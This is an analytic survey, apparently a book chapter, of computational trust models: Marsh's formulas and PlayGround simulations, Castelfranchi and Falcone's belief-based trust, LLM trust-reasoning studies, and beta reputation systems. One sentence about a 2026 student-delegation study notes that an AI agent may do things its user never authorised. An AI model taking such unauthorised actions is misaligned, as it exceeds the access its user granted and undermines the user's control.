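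In his conclusions, Marsh suggested that designers might build a better model by first deciding how a trusting agent should behave, and only then choosing the scale and the arithmetic. A designer could require, for example, that more risk never makes an agent more willing to cooperate and that more competence never makes it less willing. Marsh's threshold meets both requirements as long as competence and trust add up to more than 0.

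## How Marsh tested trusting agents

Both of Marsh's formulas need an estimate of how much an agent trusts its partner in general. The agent gets this estimate from its memories of the partner and adjusts its trust after every meeting. Marsh gave rules for both steps, then implemented them in a program in which agents moved around a board and played the Prisoner's Dilemma with whoever they met.

### From memories to an estimate

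An agent stores a trust value each time it deals with a partner. When the two meet again, the agent combines the stored values into one estimate, using a method that depends on whether it is an optimist, a pessimist or a realist.

Suppose the travel program remembers five bookings with a hotel, with trust values of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 in order of date. An optimist uses the highest value (0.9), a pessimist the lowest (0.4), and a realist the mean (0.6). If the program can hold only five values, a sixth booking with a value of 0.6 replaces the oldest. The realist's estimate then falls to 0.54 and the pessimist's stays at 0.4, but the optimist's falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The program needed a trust of about 0.77 in the earlier case of a hotel that demands full payment in advance. An optimist would therefore accept that booking before the sixth one and refuse it afterwards, although the hotel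 had done nothing wrong.

Marsh noticed this problem but expected it to be rare, because trust normally changes slowly. Forgetting is also useful. With unlimited memory, an optimist's highest remembered value could never fall, so the optimist could not lose trust in a partner that kept cheating it. Likewise, a pessimist's lowest remembered value could never rise.

### Favours owed and returned

Marsh also wanted agents to consider who owes whom a favour. Suppose Y helped X with some work last week and now asks X to help move a table. If X helps, Y's trust in X stays about the same, because Y expected X to return the favour. If X refuses, Y's trust falls sharply. If Y has forgotten that it helped X, its trust rises when X helps and falls less when X refuses.

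If Y is the one in debt, it trusts X more when X helps again, and usually doesn't lose trust when X refuses. But between close partners who help each other regularly, a sudden refusal seriously damages trust, whoever is in debt.

An unreturned favour therefore lowers trust more than a returned one raises it. Marsh thought a steep loss of trust could limit the damage from confidence tricksters, who behave well until others trust them and then cheat, because each trickster might succeed only once with any one victim. But he did not specify how large the changes should be, and his experiments did not test the rule about favours because they used a simpler one. In most of them, an agent that cooperated raised its general trust by 10 per cent if its partner also cooperated and lowered it by 10 per cent if the partner defected. If the partner alternated between the two, trust would fall by only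 1 per cent every two meetings, since 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

### The PlayGround

Marsh called his testbed the PlayGround. It ran in HyperCard on an Apple Macintosh and had a board of 10 by 19 squares. In each round, every agent tried to move one square north, south, east or west. If another agent already occupied that square, the two played one game of the Prisoner's Dilemma, usually with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier. Marsh preferred this to a tournament with matches of fixed length because it let agents get away from bad partners and stay near good ones.

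A trusting agent used the two formulas to decide whether to cooperate, then adjusted its trust. Its disposition affected its estimate but not the size of the adjustment, although Marsh thought of optimists as more forgiving than pessimists.

### How a distrustful agent learned to cooperate

In the first tests, Marsh paired a distrustful agent with a very trusting realist. The distrustful agent began with a trust of 0.08 and defected. The realist began with 0.86 and cooperated. Marsh wanted to know how long the realist would have to keep cooperating before the distrustful agent cooperated too.

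| Distrustful agent | Memory span | Round in which it first cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Realist | unlimited | not within 170 rounds |
| Realist | 10 meetings | 127 |
| Realist | 1 meeting | 22 |
| Optimist | unlimited | 13 |
| Optimist | 10 meetings | 13 |

The optimist learned quickly because its highest value was always its latest. Its trust rose by 5 per cent each time its partner cooperated, according to the program's output, though Marsh's description of the rule gives 1 per cent. The realist with an unlimited memory learned slowly because of its early low values. After 112 rounds, its trust had risen only from 0.08 to 0.09. It had 555 points and its partner had none.

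The exploited partner was slow to learn too. Each defection cut its trust by 10 per cent, from 0.86 to 0.774 in the first round, but its next estimate was the mean of all its stored values, which raised it to 0.817. After 112 rounds, its trust was still 0.59. By the same arithmetic, the other agent would have to defect more than half a million times to halve this partner's estimate. The averaging rule is enough to explain this behaviour, which Marsh compared to what Deutsch had called pathological trust in people.

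An optimist and a realist with a memory of one meeting should behave identically. But the realist's trust grew by 2.5 per cent a round instead of 5, because the program stored one value before each meeting and another after it, and the realist averaged the two.

How soon the optimist cooperated also depended on a utility of 6, although Marsh's scale for utility ends at 1. With a utility of 1 and everything else the same, it would have first cooperated in round 31 instead of round 13.

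The optimist's partner earned nothing for 12 rounds, while mutual defection would have earned it 12 points. Once both agents cooperated, it earned 2 points a round more than mutual defection would have given it, so it made up the loss in six rounds. Tit for Tat would have copied the optimist's defections, and the optimist would never have started cooperating. Against the realist, though, Tit for Tat would have earned 111 points in 112 rounds, while the realist's partner earned none. Cooperating patiently helps an agent only if its partner learns quickly, and Marsh's formulas give the agent no way to estimate how quickly its partner will learn.

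### Larger groups of agents

Marsh then put 21 agents on the board together. Some runs had seven optimists, seven pessimists and seven realists. Others had five of each and six random agents, which were equally likely to cooperate or defect. The trusting agents generally remembered ten meetings.

At first all agents moved at random. In later runs, trusting agents looked two squares in each direction. They had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the agent they trusted most, a 10 per cent chance of moving the opposite way, and a 20 per cent chance of moving in each of the other two directions. In the run with longer sight, they looked four squares ahead.

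| Run | Random agents | Highest score | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | yes | random, 230 | 105 | pessimist, 18 |
| Random movement, six sets of payoffs | yes | pessimist, 233 | 142 | realist, 64 |
| Random movement, six sets of payoffs | no | pessimist, 372 | 188 | realist, 58 |
| Directed movement | yes | random, 302 | 187 | random, 75 |
| Directed movement | no | realist, 468 | 277 | realist, 90 |
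| Directed movement, longer sight | unclear | optimist, 426 | 229 | optimist, 54 |
| Directed movement, fixed changes in trust | yes | optimist, 519 | 262 | random, 23 |

Random agents took four of the top five places in the first run. An agent that picks its moves at random averages 4 points against a partner that always cooperates, while the partner averages 1.5. The trusting agents did not stop random agents from exploiting them. Marsh suggested that they might have prevented this if they could have warned one another.

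The six sets of payoffs represented different situations. One rewarded only mutual cooperation, another rewarded defection, and a third gave 3 points whatever the agents did. Marsh was encouraged that agents chose fairly sensibly among them. When he removed the random agents, the mean score rose from 142 to 188, which he attributed to stable coalitions. That explanation is doubtful, because the agents in these runs still moved at random and could not choose to stay together.

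Directed movement produced groups. In the run without random agents, a group formed around a realist called L. After 100 rounds, Marsh scattered the agents by hand, and a group soon formed around L again. Four of the five highest scorers, including L, rejoined it.

Marsh took this as evidence that trust helps agents to build groups, and that groups help their members. But the score is a total over all meetings, so an agent in a crowd scores more because it plays more often. In a game with the usual payoffs, the two players average between 1 and 3 points each. The mean of 105 in the first run could therefore come from 35 to 105 meetings per agent, and the mean of 187 with directed movement from 62 to 187. The mean may have risen only because agents met more often, without cooperating more.

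The scores in L's run support this reading. The six that Marsh lists (468, 438, 408, 408, 333 and 90) are all multiples of 3, as they would be if those agents had cooperated at every meeting, with L meeting others 156 times and the lowest scorer only 30 times. In that case, agents that moved in the same way and always cooperated would have scored just as well without calculating whether to trust anyone. The run still shows that agents can earn high scores by cooperating.

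In the last run, Marsh replaced the percentage changes in trust with fixed steps of 0.05 for general trust. He had found that a percentage change can never turn distrust into trust, or the reverse, because the steps shrink as the value approaches 0. An agent with a trust of exactly 0 would stay there. With fixed steps, the distrustful optimist of the first tests would have cooperated in round 3 instead of round 13.

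### Selection and Tit for Tat

In three runs, Marsh added a simple form of evolution. Every 25 rounds, the lowest-scoring agent copied the strategy of the highest-scoring one, the second lowest copied the second highest, and so on through the agents with below-average scores. All scores then went back to 0.

| Strategy | Trusting agents only | With random agents | With Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
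| Optimist | 7 → 9 | 5 → 9 | 5 → 9 |
| Pessimist | 7 → 7 | 5 → 3 | 5 → 4 |
| Realist | 7 → 5 | 5 → 8 | 5 → 6 |
| Random | – | 6 → 1 | – |
| Tit for Tat | – | – | 6 → 2 |

Optimists increased in all three runs, which is some evidence in their favour. But none of these runs included an agent designed to defect every time, and optimism is most dangerous with such a partner. Marsh called the result with trusting agents inconclusive.

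The Tit for Tat agents lost because they moved around differently from the trusting agents. A Tit for Tat agent headed for the first agent it saw that had cooperated with it last time, while a trusting agent headed for the one it trusted most. The random agents had a similar disadvantage, since they could not steer at all. We can learn little from Tit for Tat's decline about its rule for choosing whether to cooperate, because according to Marsh, every meeting with a Tit for Tat agent was cooperative, so none of these agents ever had occasion to defect.

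A further run, with random movement and no evolution, gives a fairer comparison. Three of the six Tit for Tat agents finished in the top five, with scores of 129, 129 and 126, while a fourth came last with 63. The mean was 112. A realist won with 200 points, but it defected at every meeting. It succeeded by exploiting others, so its win does not show that trusting them works better than Tit for Tat.

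### Whether trust made agents more robust

Marsh claimed that trust makes independent agents more robust. To test this, he would have had to expose trusting agents to partners that turned against them, and compare them with similar agents that did not use trust. None of the reported runs did this. The closest was the first test, in which a trusting agent let its partner exploit it for over a hundred rounds.

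Marsh also reports only one run of each set-up, although the agents' movements and some of their starting values were random. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell how much of the difference between two scores is due to chance. His descriptions conflict in places. For example, he writes in the text that the run with longer sight included random agents, but in the heading of its results he writes that it did not.

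Before building the PlayGround, Marsh entered three trusting strategies in a tournament modelled on Axelrod's. One, "trust-for-tat", trusted fully until its partner defected and then relied on an estimate that started at 50 per cent. Marsh gave no scores, saying only that the strategies behaved roughly as expected and that he later changed the formulas.

Marsh printed his formulas, his payoffs and the full figures for one short run, so readers can check the program's arithmetic. Such independent checks matter for simulations of trust. In *A Replication That Failed*, Will and Hegselmann (2008) examined Michael Macy and Yoshimichi Sato's 2002 model of trust and market formation in the United States and Japan.

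The experiments show that a program can use Marsh's formulas to make decisions. Marsh wrote that it was "too early to say" whether this benefits the agents. As a next step, he proposed a strategy game involving negotiation and risk, in which people would play alongside the trusting agents.

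## Trust as beliefs about ability and willingness

In Marsh's experiments, an agent usually lowered its trust by the same percentage whenever a partner let it down, whatever the reason. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, of Italy's National Research Council in Rome, thought the reason mattered. They described trust as a set of beliefs about what a partner can do and what it will do, in *Principles of Trust for MAS* (multi-agent systems), published in 1998, and *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (2000).

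### The beliefs that make up trust

Castelfranchi and Falcone hold that only an agent with goals and beliefs can trust. An agent without goals has nothing to be disappointed about. Trust also concerns a particular action that serves a particular goal. Suppose a traveller wants a bed on Friday night, and the action is the hotel's keeping a room free. The travel program trusts the hotel if it believes the following:

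- Competence: the hotel is able to provide the room.
- Willingness: the hotel has decided to provide it.
- Persistence: the hotel will not change its mind, for instance if another guest offers more.
- Self-confidence: the hotel believes that it can provide the room.
- Dependence: the traveller needs this hotel, or is at least better off using it.
- Fulfilment: the traveller will have a bed on Friday.

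The trustee, unlike the truster, does not need goals or beliefs. Castelfranchi and Falcone start with reliance on objects and tools, which they regard as the most basic form of trust, and work up to trust based on morality and reputation. Someone relying on a watering device needs no beliefs about its intentions, because the device only has to work. Baier would call this mere reliance rather than trust.

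A person can believe that a goal will be achieved without trusting anyone in particular. A traveller may be sure of finding a bed in a large city without knowing which hotel will provide it. Castelfranchi and Falcone call this trusting "that" something will happen, as opposed to trusting "in" somebody.

Other researchers doubt that trust always involves a goal. In a 2009 paper for the AAMAS *Workshop on Trust in Agent Societies*, Robert Demolombe reports that the philosopher Andrew Jones takes the core of trust to be a belief that the trustee behaves in a regular way or conforms to some rule, whether or not the truster has a goal that depends on this. On this view, the traveller can trust a hotel in a city he never plans to visit. The broader definition fits everyday speech, but a program that has to choose a partner always has a goal.

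Demolombe separates several kinds of trust using beliefs of the form "if one thing is true of the trustee, so is another." An agent trusts a partner's sincerity if it believes that the partner believes whatever it reports. It trusts the partner's competence on a subject if it believes that the partner's beliefs about that subject are true. A hotel's program with incorrect records may sincerely report that a room has a sea view when it doesn't. The travel program would then be right to trust its sincerity but not its competence.

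### Attitude, decision and delegation

Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish between trust as an attitude, a decision and an act, all of which people call "trust". The attitude is the set of beliefs, which can be stronger or weaker. The decision is whether to rely on somebody, and it has no degrees. The act is delegation, which means leaving another party to carry out an action that one's own plan needs.

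The attitude of trust doesn't always lead to delegation. A traveller may trust a hotel but not book it because a friend has offered a spare room. Another traveller, stranded by a cancelled train, may book a hotel he hardly trusts because it has the only free room. Somebody who saw only which traveller made a booking would wrongly conclude that the stranded traveller trusts his hotel more.

The decision depends partly on how much risk the truster accepts. Castelfranchi and Falcone add a limit on acceptable damage, above which the truster refuses however unlikely the damage or large the gain. Suppose a hotel asks for a deposit of 400 pounds, offers a saving of 5 pounds, and is 99 per cent likely to honour the booking. By Coleman's condition the traveller should accept, because 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 is more than 0.01 × 400 = 4. But a traveller who cannot afford to lose more than 300 pounds would refuse.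 This limit is sensible for someone whom a single loss could ruin, but an agent that makes thousands of small bookings needs it less.

### The degree of trust

Castelfranchi and Falcone calculate the degree of trust from the strength of the truster's beliefs:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × will do,

where will do = intention × persistence.

Each factor is a number between 0 and 1. "Opportunity" covers conditions outside the trustee's control. Suppose the travel program sets opportunity at 0.95, because a flood might close the hotel. It sets the hotel's ability at 0.9, its intention at 0.9 and its persistence at 0.8. Then "will do" is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, and the degree of trust is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.72, or about 0.62.

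The formula leaves out the value of the goal, which affects the decision but not the degree of trust. In Marsh's model, by contrast, an agent's situational trust in a partner falls when the agent has less to gain. The formula also avoids the errors that negative numbers cause in Marsh's model.

Castelfranchi and Falcone assume that the factors are independent, and multiplying them is correct only if they are. Suppose half the hotels in a town are both able and willing to honour bookings, and the other half are neither. A hotel picked at random has a 0.5 chance of being able and a 0.5 chance of being willing. Multiplying these gives 0.25, but the chance that the hotel honours a booking is 0.5. The belief about self-confidence also makes independence doubtful, since a partner that doubts its ability is less likely to try. A designer could avoid the error by multiplying the chance that the hotel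 is able by the chance that it is willing if able.

The strength of a trust belief can mean how certain the truster is or how regularly the trustee behaves as described. A program may be completely certain that a hotel honours 60 per cent of its bookings, or 60 per cent certain that it honours all of them. One broken booking gives the first program little reason to change its estimate but disproves the second program's belief. Demolombe therefore grades each trust belief separately for certainty and regularity, using ranked levels such as low and high rather than numbers.

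### Equal trust in different partners

The main reason to keep the factors separate is that partners with the same degree of trust may need different treatment. Suppose an agent needs a document translated for its owner. An expert translator has an ability of 0.9 but often drops small jobs when better-paid work comes along, so the agent puts the expert's willingness at 0.5. A beginner has an ability of 0.5 and a willingness of 0.9. If nothing outside their control can go wrong, the degree of trust is 0.45 in both cases.

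Suppose a good translation is worth 60 pounds to the owner and a failed one costs the owner 60 pounds. The agent should then hire someone only if the chance of success is above one half, so it should hire neither on the present terms. It can, however, try to change the terms:

| Measure | Expert | Beginner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| Penalty for not delivering | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | at most 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
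| Training, or help from an editor | at most 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |

The table assumes that a penalty raises the expert's willingness to 0.8 and that an editor's help raises the beginner's ability to 0.8. Each measure makes that translator worth hiring, with an average gain of about 26 pounds before the cost of the measure. Either measure gains nothing when used on the other translator, even if it works perfectly. A penalty might even drive away the beginner, who would often have to pay it despite trying hard.

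About 45 in 100 jobs succeed with either translator, so an agent that only counts successes cannot choose between the measures. It has to record how the jobs fail. The expert's failures are mostly translations that never arrive, and the beginner's are mostly translations full of mistakes. The agent has no such record for a new partner, so it has to rely on other evidence. Besides the truster's own experience, Castelfranchi and Falcone mention reasoning, stereotypes, reputation and visible signs as sources for these beliefs.

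They similarly distinguish internal trust, which concerns the partner's powers and motives, from external trust, which concerns the circumstances. If the travel program doubts the hotel's honesty, it can look for a way to make cheating unprofitable. If it doubts that the hotel will stay open during flood season, it can buy insurance or choose another week.

*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who delegate tasks to an AI agent, divides trust into ability, benevolence and integrity, a related scheme from organisational psychology. An AI agent may produce good work and still do things its user never authorised. A more capable model might not correct this, but the user could limit which files and accounts the agent can reach.

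### Trust and control

Control, such as penalties, contracts and monitoring, can partly substitute for trust. Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that a truster needs less trust in its partner when the surroundings are safe, and can accept less monitoring when it trusts the partner strongly. But they deny that control replaces trust altogether, since a traveller who relies on an escrow firm still has to trust the firm.

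Monitoring can also raise trust in the partner itself. In the hotel case, the degree of trust was about 0.62, partly because the hotel might sell the room to a higher bidder. If the travel program asks for daily confirmation that the room is still available, and this raises the hotel's persistence from 0.8 to 0.95, the degree of trust rises to about 0.73. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* defines trust as reduced monitoring, so by its definition the traveller would trust the hotel less. The results are opposite because the first definition is about what the truster expects and the second is about what the truster does.

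Monitoring can also lower trust if the partner resents it. Suppose the daily requests annoy the hotel's staff, and their intention to help the traveller falls from 0.9 to 0.7. The degree of trust is then about 0.57, lower than with no monitoring. These figures are invented, and the formula cannot predict whether a partner will feel encouraged or insulted. The truster needs some idea of how the partner thinks, which is why Castelfranchi and Falcone say that trust requires a "theory of the mind" of the trustee.

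They also describe the practical problems of trusting too little or too much. A distrustful agent misses good partners, spends time on checks that interfere with the work, and gives instructions so detailed that the partner cannot use its own knowledge. An agent that trusts too much may delegate to an incompetent partner, fail to check the result, or leave the partner to make choices it cannot handle. An agent should stop collecting evidence about a partner once getting more would take more effort than the evidence is likely to be worth.

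### Whether a probability is enough

The opposing view is that an agent needs to know only the probability of success. Beliefs about ability and willingness may help the agent estimate that probability, but they have no other effect on what the agent should do. Gambetta's definition supports this view, and so does Coleman's condition, in which the probability p is the only fact about the trustee.

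Castelfranchi and Falcone agree with Williamson that the word "trust" would be redundant if it meant only a probability, but they reply that the probability has to be based on something. They imagine a father who worries that a boy walking with his daughter might assault her. The father asks his own son, who goes to the boy's school, about the boy's character and upbringing. He does not ask for the probability of an assault, and he has no interest in the boy's artistic talent or the colour of his car. A bare probability does not explain why character is relevant and the car is not, or why a promise or a friendship should change it.

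An economist can answer part of this by treating promises and friendships as incentives, since breaking a promise may damage one's reputation. Castelfranchi and Falcone object that incentives do not cover skill or self-confidence, which training can improve. This objection is a little unfair, because economists have long distinguished between workers who lack skill and workers who hold back effort. However, economists who make this distinction already use more than one number to describe each worker.

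If the agent can only accept or refuse on fixed terms, 0.45 is all it needs to know about either translator. If it can also impose a penalty or pay for an editor, it needs a probability for each option. A defender of probabilities can reply that the agent could store these numbers without representing ability or willingness. But an agent that has never fined this translator has no record from which to estimate the 0.72 for a penalty. Separate beliefs about ability and willingness let it predict the effect of a measure it has not tried.

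Castelfranchi and Falcone also claim that two people may reasonably decide differently at the same probability of success, depending on the reasons for that probability. One may hand a hard task to a partner he fully trusts but refuse to hand an equally likely to succeed easy task to a partner he doubts. This claim is weaker, because if success and failure are worth the same in both cases, the preference looks more like a matter of taste than a reason. Often, though, their worth differs. A badly run hotel loses the booking, while a dishonest one may also misuse the traveller's card. The agent should then distinguish between the two kinds of failure, but it can do so by giving each its own probability and value.

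### Language models and human theories of trust

Programmers find the theory harder to use than Marsh's formulas because a program must work out what its partner believes and intends. Language models might do this from ordinary conversation. Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Mixtral and Gemma 2 in *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (2025).

The researchers wrote five conversations between a fictional professor and a student who hopes to do a doctorate with him. The student first impresses the professor, then misses two deadlines without asking for help, and finally leaves for a job in industry. After each conversation, the models described each person's goals, assessed how much the two trusted each other, and suggested how to improve that trust. The prompt included a definition of trust drawn from Castelfranchi and Falcone, whose main parts were willingness, competence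 and safety.

The first author wrote her own answers and scored the models' answers from 0 to 3 by how closely they matched hers. For the first conversation, GPT-4o scored 3 on everything except willingness, where it scored 2. It did worse on the conversation about the second missed deadline, scoring 1 on safety. Mixtral scored 1 on the overall level of trust for that conversation, although the professor tells the student outright that trust depends on results and that he sees a pattern of delays. GPT-4o's answer for the first conversation also included an invented detail, that the professor had asked for a clear methodological approach.

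In another part of the study, the models played a professor trying to recruit a student, and then the student. As the professor, GPT-4o proposed to reply warmly, describe her research, explain the admissions process and arrange a video call. Debnath and colleagues conclude that this plan would build trust, but no real student read the messages or decided whether to apply. Agreement with one researcher's answers is also weak evidence of sound judgement. The models were given the definition, so the study shows that they can apply a theory of trust to a simple story, but not whether they would use it unprompted.

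Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, examined a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They chose GPT-J-6B, an older open model with 6 billion parameters, because researchers can read all its activations. They used GPT-4o to write one-line stories about two colleagues, Katherine and Alice. For each concept, 100 stories showed it and 100 showed its opposite, such as Alice being willing or unwilling to help Katherine finish her work.

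The researchers fed the stories to GPT-J and averaged its activations separately for the two sets. They subtracted one average from the other to get a list of 4,096 numbers, which they treated as the model's direction for that concept. They then compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. To set a threshold for a close match, they first compared 60 directions for general feelings and attitudes, such as pride and jealousy. About a fifth of the pairs had a similarity above 0.6, so they used that value.

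They compared the direction for Katherine's trust in Alice with concepts from Marsh's theory, Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, and three theories from research on organisations. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, McAllister separates trust based on competence from trust based on emotional bonds, and McKnight and colleagues study how trust begins between people who have just met.

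| Theory | Concepts compared | Average similarity to trust | Concepts above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castelfranchi and Falcone | 10 | 0.73 | 8 |
| Marsh | 9 | 0.70 | 7 |
| McAllister | 5 | 0.67 | 4 |
| McKnight | 6 | 0.66 | 5 |
| Mayer | 9 | 0.45 | 5 |

Debnath and colleagues conclude that the model's concept of trust is closest to Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory. This ranking is fragile because it depends on which words the researchers chose to represent each theory. Without benevolence, which has a similarity of −0.14, the average for McKnight's theory would rise to 0.83 and it would rank first. McKnight's theory already has the largest share of concepts above the threshold, at five out of six.

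Some of the results fit Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory poorly. Willingness and competence are close to trust, at 0.89 and 0.85, but dependence, which the theory makes one of the main beliefs, is almost unrelated to it, at 0.18. The low figure for benevolence is also puzzling, because the stories about benevolence show Alice kindly helping Katherine, much as the stories about willingness do. The measure may therefore be sensitive to small differences in the stories. GPT-4o wrote the stories, so the results may partly reflect how it portrays each concept rather than how GPT-J represents it.

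Neither study tested how a model behaves when it has something to lose. A model might correctly explain that a hotel lacks competence and still pay it in advance. *Trust Between AI Agents* came closer to measuring behavior, because it recorded how much a model checked on its partner. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly recommends judging agents that work with people by whether delegation, checking and intervention are appropriate, not only by users' approval. Researchers could test Castelfranchi and Falcone's distinction directly by giving a model a budget and the two translators' records, then seeing whether it spends the money on a penalty clause for the expert or an editor for the beginner.

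## Learning whom to trust from experience and reports

An agent that judges a partner's ability and willingness needs a number for each. Marsh set his agents' initial trust values by hand, and the agents changed them by a fixed percentage after each meeting. Around 2000, several research groups instead had agents calculate trust from records of their partners' past behavior, including reports from other agents.

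### The beta model

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, based the calculation on two numbers, a partner's good outcomes (r) and its bad ones (s):

score = (r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2).

A hotel that honoured eight bookings and broke two gets (8 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2) = 0.75. A hotel that honoured its only booking gets 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67, and an unknown hotel gets 0.5.

The added 1 and 2 come from assuming at the start that a stranger's true rate of good conduct is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each outcome then makes some rates more plausible and others less so. The result is a curve called the beta distribution, and the score is the average of that distribution. An outcome can also be partly good and partly bad. For example, a guest who got the promised room but couldn't sleep because of noise can add 0.5 to each count.

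Each new outcome counts for less as the record grows. That makes the length of the record important. Compare a hotel that has one good outcome with another that has 65 good and 32 bad:

| | One good outcome | 65 good, 32 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Score after one more bad outcome | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Chance that the true rate is above 0.8 | 36% | about 0.1% |

The travel program needs a probability of more than 0.8 before it risks 80 pounds to save 20, so for now it should refuse both hotels. But a cheap trial booking may be worthwhile at the first hotel, which could easily turn out to be reliable, while a trial at the second would waste money. A program that stored only the score could not distinguish the two cases.

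### Old evidence

A partner's behavior can change, so Jøsang and Ismail let agents gradually forget old outcomes. Before adding a new outcome, the agent multiplies both counts by a factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, the latest outcome counts in full, the one before it counts 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. The agent only has to store the two running totals.

They tested this on a partner that behaved well 25 times and then badly 25 times. Without forgetting, the score would fall below 0.5 only at the 26th bad outcome, which their test never reaches. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, it falls below 0.5 after seven. But forgetting also prevents the agent from ever becoming very sure of anyone. At 0.9, the remembered evidence never adds up to more than ten outcomes, and even a perfect partner cannot score above 0.92. The agent also forgets bad outcomes as fast as good ones, so a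 cheat's old offences fade too.

Pant and Yu (2025), in *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition*, object that standard models of this kind treat good and bad evidence alike, whereas people lose trust faster than they gain it. In their own model of organisations that both cooperate and compete, they set the rate of loss at about 0.30 and the rate of gain at about 0.10. Across 78,125 combinations of settings, trust typically fell three times as fast as it rose, mostly because they chose those rates. When they applied the model to the alliance between Renault and Nissan, it matched 49 of the 60 points they checked.

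The objection is only partly right about the beta model. For the hotel with a score of 0.75, another good outcome raises the score by about 0.02 and another bad one lowers it by about 0.06, which is also a ratio of three to one. The ratio reverses for a partner with a score of 0.25, so the two models differ there. It is not obvious that a program should copy people in this. If a broken booking costs more than an honoured one saves, Coleman's condition already includes that difference, so biasing the estimate as well would count the loss twice.

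### Reports from witnesses

An agent needs roughly 60 outcomes to estimate a rate of about 0.8 to within 0.1 either way, with 95 per cent confidence. Few travellers stay at the same hotel 60 times, but 60 different guests may have stayed there once each. Jøsang and Ismail pool their experience by adding up everyone's good and bad outcomes.

Schillo, Funk and Rovatsos (2000), in *Using trust for detecting deceitful agents in artificial societies*, wanted agents to deal with deceit in open systems, where assuming benevolence can be dangerous. Their agents observe how others behave and also use other agents' observations, which lets them adapt quickly to new surroundings. According to Ramchurn and colleagues, an agent in this model classes each partner's conduct as good or bad, rates every witness for honesty and altruism, and learns over many dealings how likely each witness is to lie.

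Suppose the travel program starts with a probability of 0.5 that a hotel is a cheat, and a witness that has told the truth in eight reports out of ten says that it is. The probability rises to 0.8. If the witness had told the truth only half the time, its report would leave the probability at 0.5.

Sandip Sen and colleagues extended the approach. Ramchurn and colleagues report that in their simulations, agents that returned favours gained in the long run from sharing what they knew, although liars did better at first. The method failed when there were too few witnesses, because an agent was then likely to meet liars that no witness had met.

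A witness can also be honest but have different standards. In Abdul-Rahman and Hailes's (2000) model, which is based on word of mouth, an agent decides whose opinions to trust more and gradually learns how to interpret each adviser's recommendations. If a friend keeps praising hotels that the traveller then finds merely adequate, the travel program can learn to read the friend's "excellent" as "adequate". This works for a consistent bias, whether it comes from taste or dishonesty, but only after the traveller has tried several of the friend's recommendations. The program would not detect an adviser who is accurate about ordinary hotels and lies only about his cousin's hotel.

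Another way to deal with different standards is to ask for separate ratings of different aspects of a deal. Ramchurn and colleagues describe REGRET, a system by Jordi Sabater and Carles Sierra in which an agent can rate a seller +1 for price and −0.5 for delivery, so a buyer in a hurry can ignore the price rating. REGRET also combines an agent's own impressions with those of its group, and with impressions of the seller's group. It does not deal with witnesses that lie strategically.

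Giorgos Zacharia and Pattie Maes designed two systems, Sporas and Histos, for online communities such as auction sites and chatrooms. Sporas calculates one reputation for each user, giving more weight to recent ratings and less to ratings from users with a poor reputation. Histos calculates a user's reputation separately for each person who asks, starting from the raters that person already trusts, so two people may get different figures for the same user.

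### Recommendation chains

If a traveller trusts a friend and the friend trusts a hotel, it does not follow that the traveller should trust the hotel. The traveller may trust the friend to repay a loan, which is no evidence that the friend is a good judge of hotels. Even if the friend knows hotels well, he may trust this one because the manager is his brother and gives him the best room.

Jøsang and Ismail let evidence pass along a chain but weaken it at every link. Their method divides an agent's opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. For a record of eight good and two bad outcomes, belief is 8/12, disbelief is 2/12 and uncertainty is 2/12. The score is belief plus half the uncertainty, which again gives 0.75.

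Now let the traveller's record with a friend's advice be eight good tips and two bad ones, and let the friend report eight good stays and two bad ones at a hotel. The program multiplies the friend's belief and disbelief in the hotel by its own belief in the friend (8/12), and treats the rest as uncertainty:

| Source of the report | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
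| The program's own experience | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| A friend | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| A friend of the friend | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The longer the chain, the closer the score comes to 0.5, the score of a complete stranger. If the program has no belief in the friend, it ignores the report. This avoids the error in Marsh's rule, which could lead an agent to trust someone because he was distrusted by another agent that it distrusted.

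Jøsang and Ismail weight a report by the reporter's general reputation, which may rest entirely on how well it delivers goods. A seller that always delivers on time can still lie about its rivals. To guard against this, an agent has to keep separate records of how a partner trades and how accurate its reports are.

Chains can also make one piece of evidence look like several. If three friends have all heard about the same guest's good stay, a program that adds up their reports counts three good outcomes and gives the hotel 0.8 instead of 0.67, the correct score for one stay. Jøsang and Ismail require reports to be independent and forbid counting the same one twice, but an agent that receives only opinions has no way to check where they came from. Bin Yu and Munindar Singh's system partly solves this problem. Ramchurn and colleagues explain that an agent in that system can answer a request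 with a referral to a better source instead of an opinion. The travel program can then question the guest directly and detect when all three friends name the same person.

### Missing and false reports

Honest ratings mislead if people with bad experiences are less likely to leave them. A hotel might disappoint 20 out of 100 guests. If half the satisfied guests leave a rating but only a tenth of the disappointed ones do, the record shows 40 good outcomes and 2 bad, for a score of 0.93. The true rate of good outcomes is 0.8, and more guests would not correct the error.

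Buyers may stay silent because they expect retaliation for criticism. Yu and Singh (2002), in *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce*, cite findings by Paul Resnick and colleagues that ratings on the auction site eBay were almost always positive. Buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were also highly correlated, which suggests that people returned praise and retaliated against criticism.

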